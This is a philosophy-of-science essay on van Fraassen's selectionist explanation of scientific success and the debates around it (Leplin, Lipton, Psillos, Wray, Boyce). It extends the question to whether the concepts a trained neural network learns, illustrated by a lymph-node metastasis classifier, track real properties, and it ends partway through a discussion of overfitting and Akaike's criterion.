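# Selectionist explanations of success in science and machine learning

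## What did van Fraassen say, and why compare theories with trained networks?

A selectionist explanation accounts for a group's success by pointing out that its unsuccessful members were removed. Suppose every restaurant on a street serves good food. One could explain this by the skill of each restaurant's cooks and the quality of its suppliers. A selectionist would say that rents on the street are high and the bad restaurants closed. Both explanations may be correct, but the selectionist one doesn't explain how the remaining restaurants make good food.

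In 1980 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a selectionist explanation for the success of science. Physicists predict the readings of their instruments very accurately, using theories about electrons, fields and other things that nobody can see, and many philosophers took this as evidence that the theories are true. Van Fraassen answered that scientists throw out theories that predict badly, so it is no surprise that the remaining ones predict well. Philosophers have argued over this reply for more than forty years. It can now also be applied to neural networks, which are programs that engineers produce by making a very long series of small changes, each meant to reduce the program's errors. The finished networks often contain internal features that seem to stand for things in the world. Perhaps the reduction of errors fully explains why those features are useful, or perhaps they are useful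 because they correspond to something real.

### The no-miracles argument

Scientific realism is the view that our best scientific theories are at least approximately true, including their claims about unobservable things. "Observable" means perceivable with the unaided senses, so planets are observable and protons are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* divides the view into three parts. The metaphysical part is that the world science investigates exists independently of anyone's mind. The semantic part is that statements about unobservable things should be taken literally, as true or false, and not as indirect descriptions of instruments. The epistemological part is that our best theories give us knowledge of the mind-independent world. A realist about electrons therefore claims much more than someone who only expects electron theory to keep predicting meter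 readings correctly. The definition includes "best" and "approximately" because most realists accept that even very good theories are probably false in some respect.

Lyons (2025), in *Believing Existence Abductions*, traces one reason for believing more than a theory's predictions to the philosopher J.J.C. Smart. In 1963, Smart wrote about galvanometers, which detect small electric currents, and cloud chambers, in which charged particles leave visible trails. If electrons exist, these instruments behave just as we should expect. If they do not, Smart thought, we have to believe in a "cosmic coincidence", or, as he put it in 1968, in "innumerable lucky accidents". Hilary Putnam gave the idea its best-known form in 1975, when he wrote that realism "is the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". According to this no-miracles argument, the extraordinary success of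 our best theories would be miraculous if they were far from the truth. Approximate truth explains the success without a miracle, so we should believe that they are approximately true.

Lyons points out that Smart and Putnam were explaining slightly different things. Smart used electrons to explain why instruments behave as they do, while Putnam used the truth of theories to explain why they succeed. Van Fraassen answered Smart by arguing that the demand for a deeper explanation of every regularity never ends, since the deeper level will have regularities of its own. He answered Putnam with the selectionist explanation.

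### Constructive empiricism

Van Fraassen set out a positive account of science, which he called constructive empiricism, in his book *The Scientific Image* (1980). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his definitions of realism and constructive empiricism. For the realist, science aims at a literally true story about the world, and to accept a theory is to believe that it is true. For the constructive empiricist, science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, and accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate. A theory is empirically adequate if it is right about everything observable, whatever else it gets wrong. As the realist Musgrave notes in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, a true theory must be empirically adequate, but an empirically adequate theory can be false.

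Van Fraassen's standard is higher than the word "adequate" suggests, because it covers all observable phenomena, past, present and future, including those that nobody will ever observe. No finite set of experiments could establish that a theory meets it. In his more exact version, a theory is a family of mathematical structures, called its models, and certain parts of each model are candidates for representing what we can observe. The theory is empirically adequate if the observable phenomena have the same structure as those parts of at least one model. The rest of that model may correspond to nothing.

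Realists and van Fraassen interpret the physicist Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge differently. A realist says that Millikan discovered a fact about an unseen particle, while van Fraassen says that he found a regularity in the observable world and used it to fill in a value the theory had left open. Both use the same number for the charge. Van Fraassen allows people to believe in electrons, but holds that practising science does not require it.

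### The mouse and the cat

Van Fraassen called the no-miracles argument "the Ultimate Argument" and gave his selectionist reply to it in a few short paragraphs on pages 39 and 40 of *The Scientific Image*. He begins by saying that science is a biological phenomenon, an activity by which one kind of organism deals with its environment. This suggests to him that an explanation of its success should resemble those biologists give. His example is why a mouse runs from a cat.

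Saint Augustine, as van Fraassen tells it, explained why a mouse runs from a cat by saying that the mouse perceives the cat as its enemy. This explanation requires that the two animals really are enemies and that the mouse's thought correctly reflects this. Van Fraassen chose the example because realists explain the success of theories the same way. They say a theory predicts well because its structure mirrors the structure of the world.

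The Darwinist refuses to ask why the mouse runs. "Species which did not cope with their natural enemies no longer exist", van Fraassen writes, and that is why we find only species that do cope. This explanation is about a whole population instead of one mouse, and it does not depend on what the mouse thinks. The mouse may have a true belief about cats, a false one that happens to make it run, or a reflex and no belief at all. As long as it runs, its descendants are equally likely to be here in each case.

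Van Fraassen then says that every theory is born into fierce competition, and only the successful ones survive. In this analogy, accurate prediction corresponds to running, truth to the mouse's correct thought, and rejection by scientists to death. "Success" here has to mean accurate prediction. If it meant only that scientists still hold the theory, the explanation would amount to saying that the survivors survived. His explanation for why the theories in our textbooks predict well is that scientists discarded the ones that did not. Wray (2018), in *But Can the Anti-Realist Explain the Success of Science?*, defends this form of the explanation. *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument* answers critics who object that it does not explain why any particular survivor succeeds.

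Van Fraassen ends the passage by saying that the surviving theories are "the ones which in fact latched on to actual regularities in nature". He therefore thought that theories survive because they fit real patterns, not by fashion or luck. Running from cats helps a mouse survive because cats really do eat mice, and a surviving theory likewise fits a pattern that would exist even if nobody had thought of the theory. Realists and van Fraassen agree on this, but they disagree about whether success also gives us reason to believe anything about the things behind the observable pattern. Theories compete on how accurately they describe the observable world, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and a theory can describe it accurately without being true.

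Ptolemy's astronomy is a well-known example of a false theory that made good predictions. It has the planets moving on circles upon circles around a stationary earth, whereas Copernicus's system has the earth going round the sun. Smart pointed out that the two systems predict almost the same apparent motions of the planets. He took this to support realism, because someone who believes Copernicus can explain why Ptolemy's system worked. Ptolemy's system is an imperfect example of empirical adequacy, though, because it is wrong about something observable. Planets are large, and an observer in the right place could watch the earth move. But the system was right about the measurements that astronomers on earth could make at the time.

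Selection can act only on how well theories fit observations somebody has made, since scientists discard the theories that clash with them. A theory that has "latched on to actual regularities" does more than fit those observations, and one that is true about unobservable things does more still. Van Fraassen admitted that believing a theory to be empirically adequate also goes beyond the evidence, but he thought it goes less far than believing the theory to be true. He therefore faces the question of whether selection can explain success on cases that nobody had tested when the theories were selected. This difficulty is separate from the dispute over unobservable things such as electrons.

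### How a network learns to classify

A small classifier shows how training works. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a neural network to decide whether a small microscope image of lymph node tissue shows breast cancer that has spread to the node (a metastasis). The network is in effect a very long formula that takes the colour values of a 96-by-96-pixel image and gives the probability that the tissue is metastatic. The formula contains millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which determine the output for each image. Pizzochero and Ratti initially set the parameters at random, so the first outputs were useless.

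Pathologists had already marked the metastases on the slides, which gave every image a correct label. The loss is the number that measures the network's error against such labels on its training data. Under one common definition, a metastatic image to which the network assigns probability *p* adds −log *p* to the loss: about 0.1 if *p* is 0.9, and about 2.3 if *p* is 0.1. Gradient descent is the training method that repeatedly moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols,

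$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the parameters together, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Pizzochero and Ratti used a refinement of this method. They took up to 32,000 images in batches of 128 and went through the whole collection twenty times, which makes about 5,000 steps. At no point did anyone write a description of a tumour into the program.

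A network can reach a low loss by memorising its training images, so engineers also test it on held-out data, which are examples from the same source not used in training. Pizzochero and Ratti held out two of the hospital's ten slides. They measured the chance that the network gives a higher probability of metastasis to a randomly chosen metastatic image than to a randomly chosen healthy one. The network scored 0.98 on the held-out slides, where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect sorting 1.

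They then tried it on all 34,904 images from a second Dutch hospital, which had prepared and stained its slides differently. A change of this sort in how the inputs come about, between training and use, is a distribution shift. The score fell to 0.94. That sounds like a small loss, and for many purposes it is, but it means that the network put about six pairs in a hundred in the wrong order where it had previously got about two wrong. (The ratio is rough, because results varied between training runs.)

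Something inside the network must separate the metastatic images from the healthy ones. Just before the output, the network converts each image into a list of 512 numbers, and when Pizzochero and Ratti plotted the training images by these numbers, each group formed a dense arc. A learned concept is an internal feature of a trained network that responds to a category in this way and also affects the network's output. Some philosophers require more before they call a feature a representation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), which is about working out what networks compute internally, adopts three conditions: the feature must carry information about the thing represented, the rest of the network must use that information, and the feature must be able to misrepresent. A feature that responds to a harmless patch of tissue, and so produces a false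 alarm, would meet the third condition.

### Does usefulness show that a concept tracks something real?

Pizzochero and Ratti describe training as selection. A network's architecture permits an enormous number of parameter settings, and training picks one of them, much as a reader might pick one theory from a library of every possible theory. Gradient descent adjusts a single network step by step, so it is debatable whether it counts as selection in van Fraassen's sense. But the resemblance is close enough that both sides of the realism dispute have turned to machine learning.

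The anti-realist arguments came first. Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, suggested that networks which predict well without any stated account of what exists might bring about "the triumph of anti-realism over realism". *Explanation from Specification* (2020) made the link to van Fraassen explicit, saying that a network that accurately predicts a property of molecules contains "empirically adequate knowledge", which on his view is the main objective of science. This claims too much for the network, because empirical adequacy requires being right about every observable case, and a test set contains only some of the observed ones. On the realist side, *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* applies Putnam's argument to networks, arguing that their success would be miraculous if their internal representations did not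 at least roughly correspond to things in the world. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) is more cautious. It says that networks may well encode scientifically meaningful entities that nobody supplied to them, as when networks trained on protein sequences acquire representations of protein structure, but that these representations are usually implicit and hard to read.

The parallel question is whether a learned concept's usefulness shows that it tracks a real property, when training keeps whatever lowers the loss. A concept tracks a property if it varies with that property because of the property, even when surface cues change. But "real property" is still too vague, since at least three different things could explain the hospital network's success.

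It could be a regularity in the training data. At the first hospital, for example, slides with metastases might have happened to take up slightly more dye. A feature that responded to the deeper colour would lower the loss, and it would also do well on the held-out slides, because they came from the same laboratory and share the quirk. Testing on held-out data can therefore reveal memorising, but not a quirk of the laboratory. The quirk is still real, so a feature that responded to it would have latched on to an actual regularity, as van Fraassen said of theories.

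It could be a regularity that holds across a distribution shift, such as crowded and enlarged cell nuclei, which look much the same under either hospital's stain. The score of 0.94 is decent evidence that the network relies on such a regularity. But the score covers only one shift, between two hospitals in the same country that used the same pair of dyes, and a pattern that holds across those two hospitals may fail elsewhere.

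The concept could instead track the property it is named after, metastasis itself, which is the presence of cells that have travelled from a tumour in the breast. Neither a network nor a pathologist at a microscope has access to a cell's history, but a concept can still track metastasis through its visible effects. The test is how the concept responds when the usual appearance and the disease do not occur together. Lymph nodes sometimes contain harmless glandular cells that look much like a metastasis, and a concept that responded to those just as strongly would be tracking an appearance. Pizzochero and Ratti call the patterns common to both hospitals the ones that distinguish metastatic from healthy tissue, but they add that their argument does not need a realist reading of those patterns, and at one point they speak only of whatever part of the image a pathologist would call "metastasis".

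These possibilities loosely resemble the steps from fitting past observations, to empirical adequacy, to truth. Van Fraassen drew his line at the limits of human eyesight, but many of the concepts that networks learn, such as "dog" or "wheel", refer to observable things. A network is limited by its input and its labels. Anything that affects neither the pixels nor the pathologists' labels does not affect the loss. If deeper dye, crowded nuclei and metastasis went together in every training image, a feature that responded to any one of them would fit the labels equally well, and the loss alone could not distinguish the one that doctors care about.

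## Does weeding out failures explain why a particular survivor succeeds?

Van Fraassen's reply has to work for theories before anyone can extend it to neural networks. Most of his critics accept that discarding failures explains why scientists hold successful theories, but they object that it doesn't explain why any particular one of those theories succeeds. Realists have pressed this missing-explanation objection since the 1980s.

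### Two questions about success

In 2002 the philosopher Eric Barnes pointed out that people who call the success of science a miracle may have either of two facts in mind. One is that scientists are remarkably good at choosing theories that predict well, which is the basis of what Barnes called the miraculous choice argument. The other is that the particular theories they have chosen predict well, which is the basis of what he called the miraculous theory argument.

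The choice question is about scientists and their methods, while the theory question is about a theory's content and how it relates to the world. Suppose a complete account of the electron washed up on a beach in a bottle, and its predictions were excellent. There would be no selection process to examine, but we could still ask why the account worked so well.

Larry Laudan had drawn nearly the same distinction in 1984, as Busch notes in *No new miracles, same old tricks*. But Busch words the choice question as why our methods succeed in picking out approximately true theories, and a selectionist would not grant that they do. Barnes's wording assumes only that the chosen theories predict well, which both sides accept. Laudan set the theory question aside because he thought people usually mean something else when they ask about the success of science. Barnes also rejects the miraculous theory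 argument, and the philosopher P.D. Magnus sympathises with his reasons.

Van Fraassen answered the two questions separately. He meant the mouse and the cat to explain only why scientists have successful theories. He says a particular theory succeeds because certain observable regularities hold, which make the theory empirically adequate. As in his answer to Smart, he doesn't think those regularities need further explanation.

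Some realists reply that it would itself be a miracle if a false theory happened to be correct about everything observable. Others say it is circular to explain a theory's success by its empirical adequacy. For Musgrave, the fact to be explained is that all of a theory's observable predictions are true, which is just what "empirically adequate" means. In his analogy, "it is raining" explains why the streets are wet, but "everything looks as if it were raining" does not.

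Musgrave's treatment of Ptolemy illustrates the kind of explanation the critics want instead. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn sometimes appear to stop and move backwards against the stars. Copernicus explained this as the earth overtaking them on its yearly orbit of the sun. In Ptolemy's system, the earth stands still and each of these planets goes once a year round the smaller of its two circles, called an epicycle, which produces the same effect. His system got the backward motions right because the yearly period he gave the epicycles was really the period of the earth's orbit.

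That explains one theory's success, which no history of how astronomers discarded rival systems would do. The explanation also doesn't require Ptolemy's theory to be true. Musgrave attributes the correct predictions to a true part of the theory, which describes how the earth, the sun and these planets move relative to one another.

### Tennis players and red hair

The realist Jarrett Leplin gave the best-known statement of the objection in 1997, using the Wimbledon finalists as an example. The difficulty of getting through the tournament is a reasonable explanation of why the finalists are such great players, but it does not explain why these two people in particular are great at tennis. They got through the tournament because they are great players, so the tournament can hardly explain why they are great.

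Peter Lipton's example is a club that admits only people with red hair. The rule explains why everyone in the club has red hair. It doesn't explain why a given member has red hair, and one way to see this is to imagine that she had never joined. Her hair would be just as red. In the same way, a theory that scientists had never tested or compared with anything would make the same predictions, and they would be just as accurate. (The club leaves its members' hair alone, whereas training changes the network it acts on, so it is a further question whether the objection applies there.)

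Philip Kitcher thought that van Fraassen had borrowed a shallow version of Darwinism. Van Fraassen's Darwinist tells us not to ask why the mouse runs from the cat. As Boyce recounts in *The Coincidentalist Reply to the No-Miracles Argument*, Kitcher pointed out that Darwinists not only note that the surviving species were fit, but also ask what about the organisms and their surroundings made them fit. A biologist would want to know how a mouse detects a cat and what makes it bolt.

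Musgrave went further in 1988 and argued that the explanation is close to a tautology. Saying that the mouse would otherwise have died out doesn't explain why it is biologically successful, because biological success mostly consists in surviving. This objection does less damage to van Fraassen's argument, in which success means accurate prediction. If scientists had kept the oldest theories, or the ones with the most famous authors, the survivors would not have predicted especially well. The fact that scientists discard inaccurate theories therefore helps explain why the surviving theories predict accurately. Leplin's and Lipton's examples are harder to answer, because both philosophers grant that the selectionist has explained something and ask about something else.

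### Is truth like a gene?

In 1999, Stathis Psillos developed Lipton's club example into a fuller argument for realism. An organism's phenotype is its observable traits, and its genotype is the genes it carries. Psillos treats a theory's empirical success as its phenotype and its approximate truth as its genotype. On this view, van Fraassen's explanation is correct but incomplete, because it mentions only the phenotype. The club selects for red hair, but a member's genes explain why that member has it. Likewise, Psillos says, scientists select theories for success, but approximate truth is the underlying feature that makes all the successful ones succeed.

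A 2024 reply in the *Journal for General Philosophy of Science* examined the biology and found that it does not help Psillos. Only about 80 percent of red-haired people have the genotype associated with red hair, and some people who carry that genotype have hair of another colour. A phenotype generally results from genes and environment together, so no genotype guarantees its trait. If truth were related to success as this genotype is to red hair, some successful theories would not be even approximately true, and some approximately true theories would fail. Anti-realists have made both claims since Laudan's work in the early 1980s.

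Eyes are an even worse example for Psillos. They evolved independently several times, and different lineages build them with different genes, but they all exist because light is useful to animals that can detect it. Similarly, wherever there is a regularity to exploit, scientists may end up with some theory that exploits it, and these theories may have no deeper feature in common.

The biological case also undermines the idea that genes always give a deeper explanation than selection does. People with the red-hair genotype usually have fair skin and a higher risk of skin cancer. Fair skin makes vitamin D more efficiently, which is an advantage where sunlight is weak, so the genotype spread in such places. Selection therefore helps explain why people there have the genes. Admission to Lipton's club doesn't explain why its members have them, because the club only chooses among people whose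 hair colour is already settled.

I don't think any of this answers the original objection. Suppose two members of the club have red hair because of different genes. The club still doesn't explain why either of them has red hair. Psillos can no longer claim that there must be a single explanation for every success, or use genetics to support his argument. But a realist can still demand an explanation of each particular success, using Leplin's tennis players instead of biology.

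### Wray's defence

K. Brad Wray, who has done more than anyone to develop van Fraassen's two paragraphs, mostly doesn't try to meet that demand. He says the selectionist is explaining why scientists have successful theories at all, and that selection alone is enough to explain this. He sees this as an advantage over realism, because scientists have sometimes had two successful theories that contradict each other, and have often had successful theories that turned out to be false. Selection can explain all of these cases, including those that truth can't.

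Wray also argues that predictive success is relative. A theory counts as successful if it does better than its available rivals by the standards of its time, and those standards can be low. Medieval astronomers were generally content to put a planet in the right sign of the zodiac, which meant getting its position to within about fifteen degrees, or thirty times the width of the full moon. Since scientists set the standards and can adjust them, Wray finds it unsurprising that some theory always meets them.

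van der Merwe (2023), in *Grounding the Selectionist Explanation for the Success of Science*, objects that this puts too much weight on scientists' interests and preferences. If those ultimately decided which theories survive, science should look like art, where tastes change radically. Yet scientists have kept to one demand for a very long time, namely that a theory make claims that they can test against the physical world. van der Merwe concludes that the world explains how scientists select, and so ultimately explains why their theories succeed. An anti-realist can accept this. Van Fraassen said much the same when he wrote that the survivors had latched on to actual regularities.

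Wray may not hold the extreme view that van der Merwe attributes to him, since he also says that scientists tend to discard theories that conflict with what they have observed. Either way, the appeal to changing standards has a weakness. Lowering the pass mark ensures that somebody passes an exam, but it doesn't make anyone's answers right. Smart and Putnam were impressed by how accurate the predictions of physics are, and they would have been just as impressed if those predictions had no standard to meet.

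### Do the two explanations compete?

Wray regards the realist and selectionist explanations as rivals. He argues that if selection explains success whether or not the theories are true, we cannot justifiably infer truth from success. Kok Yong Lee disagreed in 2021, using a framework from animal behaviour research that separates the different questions a biologist can ask about the same trait.

Park (2022), in *The Realist and Selectionist Explanations for the Success of Science*, sets out Lee's argument with the example of an elephant's long nose. One explanation is that elephants have genes that make the nose grow long. Another is that long-nosed elephants survived and short-nosed ones died out. Biologists accept both, and someone who knew only one would have an incomplete understanding of the nose. Lee thinks that, in the same way, truth is the mechanism that makes a theory succeed and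 selection is the history that left us with it, so the two explanations complement each other.

Park replies that explanations can complement each other only if both are true. The Greeks explained lightning by the anger of Zeus, and meteorologists explain it by the collision of warm and cold air. Nobody thinks these explanations complement each other, because nobody now believes the one about Zeus. Saying that truth and selection complement each other therefore assumes that the realist explanation is correct, which Wray denies.

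This seems right about the word "complement", but Lee only needs the two explanations to be compatible, and Park agrees that they are. If both could be true, the selectionist explanation does not refute the realist one, though it doesn't support it either. The elephant example shows that there must be some mechanism behind the nose. By analogy, there may be some mechanism behind a theory's success, but truth is only one candidate.

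Park also objects that selectionists rely on evolutionary theory. If they need that theory to be true, they are realists about at least one theory, and their explanation defeats its own purpose. A reviewer of Park's paper answered with Leplin's tennis players. Anyone can see that a finalist had to win a series of matches, and nobody needs a theory of genes to understand why the finalists are good. Park considers this the reviewer's most forceful objection. He responds that the anti-realist's usual doubts about scientific theories would, if taken seriously, undermine such everyday observations as well. This response is not very convincing, because the failure of old theories gives no reason to doubt that Wimbledon has qualifying rounds.

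Shech (2022), in *Darwinian-Selectionist Explanation, Radical Theory Change, and the Observable-Unobservable Dichotomy*, argues that Wray needs to take a stance on inductive inference, which is reasoning from observed cases to others. Shech also sees a gap in the realist account, because a theory's truth may explain why its predictions come out right but not how people managed to find a true theory. Perhaps they managed it because the world happens to be orderly enough for induction to work. Wray answered that the dispute over realism does not require him to explain why induction works.

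### The lucky psychic

Unlike Wray, Boyce grants the critics, for the sake of argument, that anti-realists have no adequate explanation of why any particular theory succeeds and so must regard each success as an extraordinary coincidence. He argues that this need not bother anti-realists, and he calls the position coincidentalism.

His argument begins with a company called Psychics-R-Us, whose staff may mislead customers but never say anything false. A customer asks for a genuine psychic. The customer uses a random number generator to pick a number from 000 to 999, gets 137, and types it into the company's computer. Clara, who has no indication of the number, soon sends him a message saying that it is 137. The customer is impressed, since a guesser would have had only one chance in a thousand of being right.

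Then he finds out how the company chose Clara. Each of 100,000 candidates independently typed in a guess, and the computer removed everyone who was wrong and picked one of the remaining candidates at random. At odds of one in a thousand, about 100 candidates will be right by luck. The customer was practically certain to hear from somebody who had the right number, so he asks for his money back.

The company objects that the customer has explained only why it sent him someone with the right answer, not how Clara got it right. This is the missing-explanation objection, and it plainly fails here. The customer can agree it is surprising that Clara, of all people, guessed correctly, and still have no good reason to think she is psychic.

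It helps to add an assumption that is not in Boyce's story. Suppose that exactly one of the 100,000 candidates is a true psychic, who always gets the number right. About 100 others will also get it right by luck. The computer then picks from about 101 people, and the chance that it picks the psychic is about 1 in 101. (The number of lucky guessers varies, and averaging over that variation gives a chance of almost exactly 1 in 100.)

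Before the test, the chance that Clara was the psychic was 1 in 100,000. Now it is about 1 in 100, so her selection has made the hypothesis about a thousand times more probable. That is very strong evidence, but the hypothesis was so improbable before the test that it is still almost certainly false. The chance that the company would send a true psychic, whoever that turned out to be, was already about 1 in 100 before the customer heard Clara's name, and hearing it did not change that chance.

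### Boyce's argument in symbols

Boyce makes the same point about theories using probabilities. He calls a theory "truthlike" if it has whatever property the realist uses to explain success, such as truth or approximate truth. For a particular theory $t$, he defines five claims:

- $E_t$: $t$ is empirically successful.
- $T_t$: $t$ is truthlike.
- $W$: scientists select theories by a process that discards unsuccessful ones.
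- $S_t$: on a given occasion, scientists selected $t$ by that process.
- $T_W$: whichever theory they select on that occasion, if any, is truthlike.

The realist's argument about a particular theory is that $P(E_t \mid T_t)$ is high and $P(E_t \mid \neg T_t)$ is low, so that the theory's success strongly confirms that it is truthlike. The missing-explanation objection adds that this remains so when we take the selection process into account:

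$$P(E_t \mid T_t \,\&\, W) \text{ is high, and } P(E_t \mid \neg T_t \,\&\, W) \text{ is low.}$$

Boyce doesn't deny this. But strong confirmation does not make the theory probably truthlike. Thinking that it does commits the base-rate fallacy of ignoring how probable a hypothesis was before the evidence came in. He also points out that besides $E_t$, we know $S_t$ (that $t$ came through the selection process), and we should use everything we know when we revise our beliefs.

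The realist can restate the argument with the fuller evidence, since a truthlike theory is much more likely to be selected than one that isn't:

$$P(S_t \mid T_t \,\&\, W) \gg P(S_t \mid \neg T_t \,\&\, W).$$

Boyce also grants this. In the version with one psychic, these probabilities are about 1 in 100 if Clara is the psychic and about 1 in 100,000 if she isn't.

His own argument has two steps. Once we know that scientists selected $t$, the claim that $t$ is truthlike and the claim that the selected theory is truthlike stand or fall together. They must therefore have the same probability:

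$$P(T_t \mid S_t \,\&\, W) = P(T_W \mid S_t \,\&\, W).$$

The other step is about what we learn when we find out which theory scientists selected. This should raise our confidence in $T_W$ only if $t$ was more likely to be selected on the assumption that $T_W$ is true. Boyce argues that it was not, as long as we had no special reason beforehand to think that $t$ was one of the truthlike theories. In symbols, $P(S_t \mid T_W \,\&\, W) \le P(S_t \mid W)$, and it follows from Bayes's theorem that

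$$P(T_t \mid S_t \,\&\, W) \le P(T_W \mid W).$$

So once we learn that $t$ was the survivor, we should be no more confident that $t$ is truthlike than we were beforehand that the process would deliver a truthlike theory.

A realist might object that there is often a special reason to favour $t$ beforehand, because scientists prefer theories that are simple and that fit with theories they already accept. Boyce replies that fitting with accepted theories is a sign of truth only if those theories are truthlike, and that simplicity is a sign of truth only if simpler theories are more often true. The realist can't assume either condition in an argument meant to establish realism. Independent evidence for these conditions would strengthen the realist's position, but that evidence, rather than the no-miracles argument, would then support realism.

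### The pool and the bias

The customer doubts Clara in this story, but with different candidates or a different way of choosing among them, he should believe that she is psychic. The table shows the effect of changing one detail at a time in the version with a single true psychic.

| Set-up | Expected lucky guessers | Chance that the chosen candidate is psychic |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100,000 candidates, one psychic, three-digit number | 100 | 1% |
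| The same, but with 900 psychics | 99 | 90% |
| Only ten candidates, one of them psychic | 0.01 | over 99% |
| 100,000 candidates, one psychic, six-digit number | 0.1 | 95% |
| As in the first row, but the computer is 100 times as likely to pick the psychic as any given lucky guesser | 100 | 50% |

The same two things matter for theories. One is the candidate pool, meaning the theories scientists choose from and how likely each was to be proposed. If most of the theories that would pass the tests are truthlike, the survivor probably is too. The other is whether scientists' choice among the successful candidates is biased towards truthlike ones. Boyce says a selectionist must be able to reasonably doubt both that most of the successful candidates are truthlike and that the choice among them is biased in this way.

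Severe tests get rid of only lucky guessers, so the row with the six-digit number doesn't by itself favour realism, even though physicists test their theories far more severely than Psychics-R-Us tests its candidates. Suppose that 100 of the candidates have a hidden camera trained on the customer's keyboard. They will get the number right however long it is, and the single psychic will again be only one of about 101 survivors. Like a candidate with a camera, a false theory that is right about everything observable doesn't succeed by luck, and no observation can eliminate it.

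Realists and Boyce disagree about whether there are many such theories. Realists point out that scientists have often had only one or two serious candidates to choose from, which makes the pool look more like the ten people in the table than the 100,000. Boyce answers that the field is small partly because scientists have already applied preferences such as simplicity, and that many more theories might fit the observations if they had not. The comparison is weak here because the 100,000 candidates actually typed in their guesses, whereas nobody has proposed most of the rival theories Boyce has in mind. A theory that nobody was likely to propose was unlikely to be the survivor, so we can't infer from the mere possibility of many false rivals how probable it was that scientists would end up with one of them.

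Boyce leaves this question open, and his conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. He argues that if selectionists have a good answer to the miraculous choice argument, they also have one to the miraculous theory argument. A good answer to the choice argument requires that one can reasonably doubt that the process favours truthlike theories, and by the reasoning above, that doubt carries over to each theory the process delivers. The reverse does not hold, because someone could show that no particular success needs a realist explanation and still be unable to say why scientists choose so well. Boyce therefore recommends that both sides drop the theory question and argue about the choice question.

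He leaves open whether selectionists can answer the choice question. He shows only that anti-realists can resist the no-miracles argument without explaining a particular theory's success. There may still be an explanation worth finding, as there was for Ptolemy's one-year epicycles. Clara's lucky guess gives the customer no reason to think she would get a second number right, whereas scientists often rely on a theory in cases where nobody has yet had a chance to weed out the failures.

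## Can selection explain success on cases it never tested?

General relativity predicted that the sun would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, about a two-thousandth of a degree. In 1919, expeditions to Brazil and the island of Príncipe photographed stars close to the sun during a total eclipse and found roughly that amount of bending. Nobody had measured the bending before, so scientists could not have picked the theory for getting the angle right.

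Because of successes like this, most realists who defend the no-miracles argument now base it on novel predictions, which are correct predictions of things a theory's inventors did not use to build it. These realists can accept that selection explains why theories fit existing observations, but selecting theories by their past results seems to imply nothing about their future results.

### Prediction and accommodation

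A theory accommodates an observation if somebody built the theory to fit it. It predicts the observation if it fits even though nobody built it to. The difference is not about dates. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit slowly turns in a way Newton's theory could not fully account for. On Elie Zahar's account, Einstein did not use this fact in constructing general relativity, so the theory predicted it, although the fact was old. (Whether a neural network's outputs are predictions in this sense is a separate question.)

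Roger White sharpened the distinction in a 2003 argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out. He argues that we need to explain why a theorist selected a theory that entails an observation. The entailment itself is a matter of logic and has no cause. One explanation is that she designed the theory to entail the observation. The other is that her selection was "reliably aimed at the truth", meaning that her way of arriving at the theory gave her a good chance of being right. White compares her to an archer, whose arrow in the bull's-eye is evidence of good aim unless somebody painted the target around it afterwards.

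White's argument is about how theorists choose theories, so it belongs with what Barnes called the miraculous choice argument. An anti-realist could accept most of it but say that good theorists aim reliably at empirical adequacy rather than truth.

Patrick Maher's thought experiment shows why prediction impresses people. One person watches 99 coin flips that follow no apparent pattern, then lists the results and predicts heads for the hundredth. A second person predicts all 100 flips before the first one. Her first 99 predictions are right, and her prediction for the hundredth is also heads. Both people hold the same hypothesis on the same evidence, but almost anyone would rather bet with the second. The chance of predicting 99 flips correctly by luck is about 1 in 600 billion billion billion, so she very probably has some reliable method.

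Marc Lange then changed Maher's example so that the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. In this version, both people seem about equally trustworthy on the hundredth flip. Lange concluded that the second person's success mattered in Maher's version because it was the only sign that the flips were connected, not because prediction matters in itself.

### Why a good fit can be cheap

Suppose a student hangs equal weights from a spring. The spring is 100 millimetres long, and each weight really lengthens it by 10, but her readings are off by about a millimetre. She tries two formulas for the length $y$ with $x$ weights. One is a straight line, with two adjustable numbers. The other is a curve with five:

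$$y = a + bx + cx^2 + dx^3 + ex^4.$$

The best-fitting line is $y = 100.6 + 9.8x$. With five adjustable numbers, the curve can pass exactly through any five readings.

| Weights | Her reading (mm) | Real length | Straight line | Curve |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 111 | 110 | 110.4 | 111 |
| 2 | 119 | 120 | 120.2 | 119 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 | 130.0 | 130 |
| 4 | 141 | 140 | 139.8 | 141 |
| 5 | 149 | 150 | 149.6 | 149 |
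| 6 | none | 160 | 159.4 | 151 |
| 7 | none | 170 | 169.2 | 144 |

The curve fits the five readings exactly, while the line misses by up to 1.2 millimetres. But the curve predicts that a sixth weight will hardly stretch the spring and that a seventh will make it shorter. It fits the student's measurement errors as closely as it fits the spring's behaviour, which is called overfitting. If she discards whichever formula fits her readings worse, she will wrongly keep the curve.

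One remedy is to penalize a formula for its flexibility. The statistician Hirotugu Akaike showed how to estimate how accurately a family of formulas will predict by taking the logarithm of the probability that its best-fitting member assigns to the data, then subtracting the number of adjustable numbers. Suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one millimetre. The logarithm is then minus half the sum of the squared misses, plus a constant that is the same for both formulas and can be ignored. The line has squared misses that add up to 3.6 and two adjustable numbers, so it scores −1.8 − 2 = −3.8. The curve has no misses and five adjustable numbers, so it scores 0 − 5 = −5. The line has the higher score, so by this estimate it should predict better.

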